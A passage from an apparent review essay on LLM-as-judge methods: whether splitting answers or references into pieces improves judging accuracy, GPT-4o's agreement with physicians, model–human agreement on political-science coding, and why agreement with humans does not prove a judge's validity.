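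The incomplete answers also may not have deserved a lower label. Zhang labelled 60 answers, including ten of the incomplete ASQA ones, and called nine of those ten fully supported. One gave the date on which the US states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress. Judged against Zhang's labels, splitting the answer did best, with 54 or 55 correct verdicts out of 60, and splitting the reference did worst, with 50 to 52.

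These differences are small and depend on one person's labels, but they show that the large gain on ASQA comes from enforcing a standard that even the researcher who built the test didn't apply when reading the answers. A developer should decide whether an omission counts as a fault before choosing what to split.

### Comparisons with a stronger baseline

Splitting looks less useful when the whole-answer judge is a good one. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, used a baseline in which a model writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. Their split version works like this:

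1. The model judges 1,985 pairs of responses and collects the cases where it disagrees with the reference label.
2. It turns these mistakes into questions about which response is better on some point, and software groups the questions into 25 clusters.
3. For each new pair, the model picks the relevant clusters and answers their questions with "A", "B" or "not applicable". The response with more votes wins.

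The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new pairs, leaving out those on which the split judge's votes tied.

| Judge | Whole-answer | Split into questions | Share of pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |

The split judge did significantly worse for two of the models, and the difference for the third was not statistically significant. Leaving out ties also makes the split judge look better. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, Qwen's gap grows from 3.5 points to 6.3. The split judge also had an advantage, since its questions came from labelled mistakes and the baseline used no labels.

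At full depth, each comparison takes about 282 model calls instead of one, although two questions per cluster were enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

SESSE did help on some types of prompt. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on prompts that a model should refuse. But on a set of safe prompts that only sound dangerous, splitting reduced accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, because the judge applied irrelevant safety questions. So the gain may again have come partly from making the judge stricter.

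The main benefit of SESSE is probably its record of votes. If a verdict looks wrong, a developer can see which questions led to it and check those answers. That could justify using SESSE even without a gain in accuracy, though Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people find mistakes faster this way.

Results are more favourable for DeCE, a method for judging professional answers such as legal advice. It scores precision (whether the answer's statements are accurate and relevant) separately from recall (whether the answer covers the required points). *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares it favourably with a naive LLM judge. But three of DeCE's five developers also worked on *Thomson*, and a naive judge is a weak baseline. Some of DeCE's advantage could come from its more detailed criteria rather than from splitting the judgement.

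Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the task did not improve on a fair baseline, and traced earlier gains to training on human labels. A split judge that learns from human scores how much to weight each criterion may beat an untrained whole-answer judge even if splitting has no effect. A fair test would train both judges on the same labels.

The choice of baseline may also explain why splitting looked so good in REVEAL. A model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict may already divide up the problem, so splitting it beforehand would help less. This is only a guess, because REVEAL and SESSE also differed in their tasks and models, and Zhang didn't compare reasoning models with other models.

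### GPT-4o and the physicians

Bologna and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the two sets of instructions from their medical study and measured how well its judgements agreed with the physicians' average ratings.

The results depended on how the sentence verdicts were scored. With a three-point scale for each sentence, the sentence-level instructions improved agreement on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. When the sentence verdicts were combined into one yes/no verdict per answer, the sentence-level instructions reduced agreement on all three.

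False alarms may explain the difference for correctness, because one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to fail a whole answer. If GPT-4o had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, independently of the others, it would fail about 17% of correct six-sentence answers.

GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, and sometimes better. But this comparison favours the model, because it is compared with the average of several physicians' ratings, which is steadier than one physician's rating. Suppose every physician and the model are each right 85% of the time on yes/no questions and make errors independently. Two physicians would agree with each other 75% of the time, while the model would agree with the majority of three physicians 81% of the time, so it would look better than a physician despite being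 equally accurate.

Lopsided labels are a problem here too, because a judge that called every sentence correct would agree with a typical physician about 97% of the time. Bologna and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge to supplement experts rather than replace them.

### Texts that divide people

Models may have trouble with the same items that people find difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models followed the same written instructions to answer a yes/no question about each text, such as whether it contained negative campaigning. The researchers labelled the texts without discussing them.

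Human agreement varied widely, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and all the models except the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

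The researchers also held out one person's labels at a time and compared them with the models' labels. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the held-out label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% when they didn't. In the other studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the people. This fits the results for UPHELD, where an LLM judge matched the human verdict less often when annotators were divided.

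The 66% figure means that on divided texts, the models sided with the majority 66% of the time and with the lone dissenter 34% of the time. With only two possible labels, whenever the other two people disagree, the held-out person must agree with one of them, forming a 2–1 majority. Three labels are too few to tell whether the dissenter made a mistake or holds a view that half of all readers would share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses items with 100 human labels each, which makes the two cases easier to distinguish.

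Nakamura and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes mainly from ambiguous texts and instructions rather than from faults in the models. Difficult texts could also cause it. If a passage requires knowledge that many readers lack, both people and models may get it wrong more often, even though it has a right answer.

The researchers have better evidence for ambiguity from one of the 14 studies, the only one for which they rewrote vague instructions. Agreement among the three people rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64. The people had written the new instructions themselves after labelling the same texts once, which may have helped them agree. The models had only the written instructions, so their improvement is more convincing. However, two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

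Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models on quality alone. But their coders had no training or practice, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Matching the agreement of untrained coders is therefore a fairly low standard. The 165 crowd workers who labelled some of the texts set an even lower one, since they agreed with the coders less than the models did.

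### Why agreement doesn't show that a judge is right

Choosing an LLM judge only by its agreement with people can favour a judge that shares their mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a bad argument like the egg argument, and most people accept them. A model that also accepts all 20 could agree with the human majority on all 100 answers. A better judge that rejects those 20 would agree on at most 80.

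Agreement between models has the same weakness, given the correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured. Splitting the task may not help, because the models could give the same wrong answer even when asked only about the faulty step.

A judge may also agree with people without using the criteria it was given. Developers train many models on human preferences, so a model may favour text that people tend to like. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues raise this possibility and test how much prompt instructions affect LLM judges' assessments. If a judge gives nearly the same scores with and without a rubric, its agreement with people is weak evidence that it can apply the rubric to unusual cases.

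A direct test of validity needs items whose faults are known independently of the judgements being tested. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues tested human judges this way by planting errors in summaries, and a project could use the same summaries to compare LLM judges that rate whole answers with those that rate them piece by piece. It would also have to include sound summaries, so that a judge couldn't do well just by being strict. If the question is how people feel about a joke or a story, there may be no fault to plant, and the right comparison is with the full distribution of human labels.

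Human labels are still useful where a model is unsure, but how much they help depends on why it is unsure. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which models disagree, because those texts can reveal gaps in the instructions. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, instead tries to separate items on which experts really disagree from items on which the judge lacks information. More labels can supply the missing information, but they can't remove real disagreement among experts.

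Lail, who works for the company Composo AI, tested this on ChaosNLI. For the same number of expert labels, choosing items by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by its total uncertainty. The judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. But a much simpler rule, asking experts about the items with the fewest labels so far, worked as well as Lail's method.
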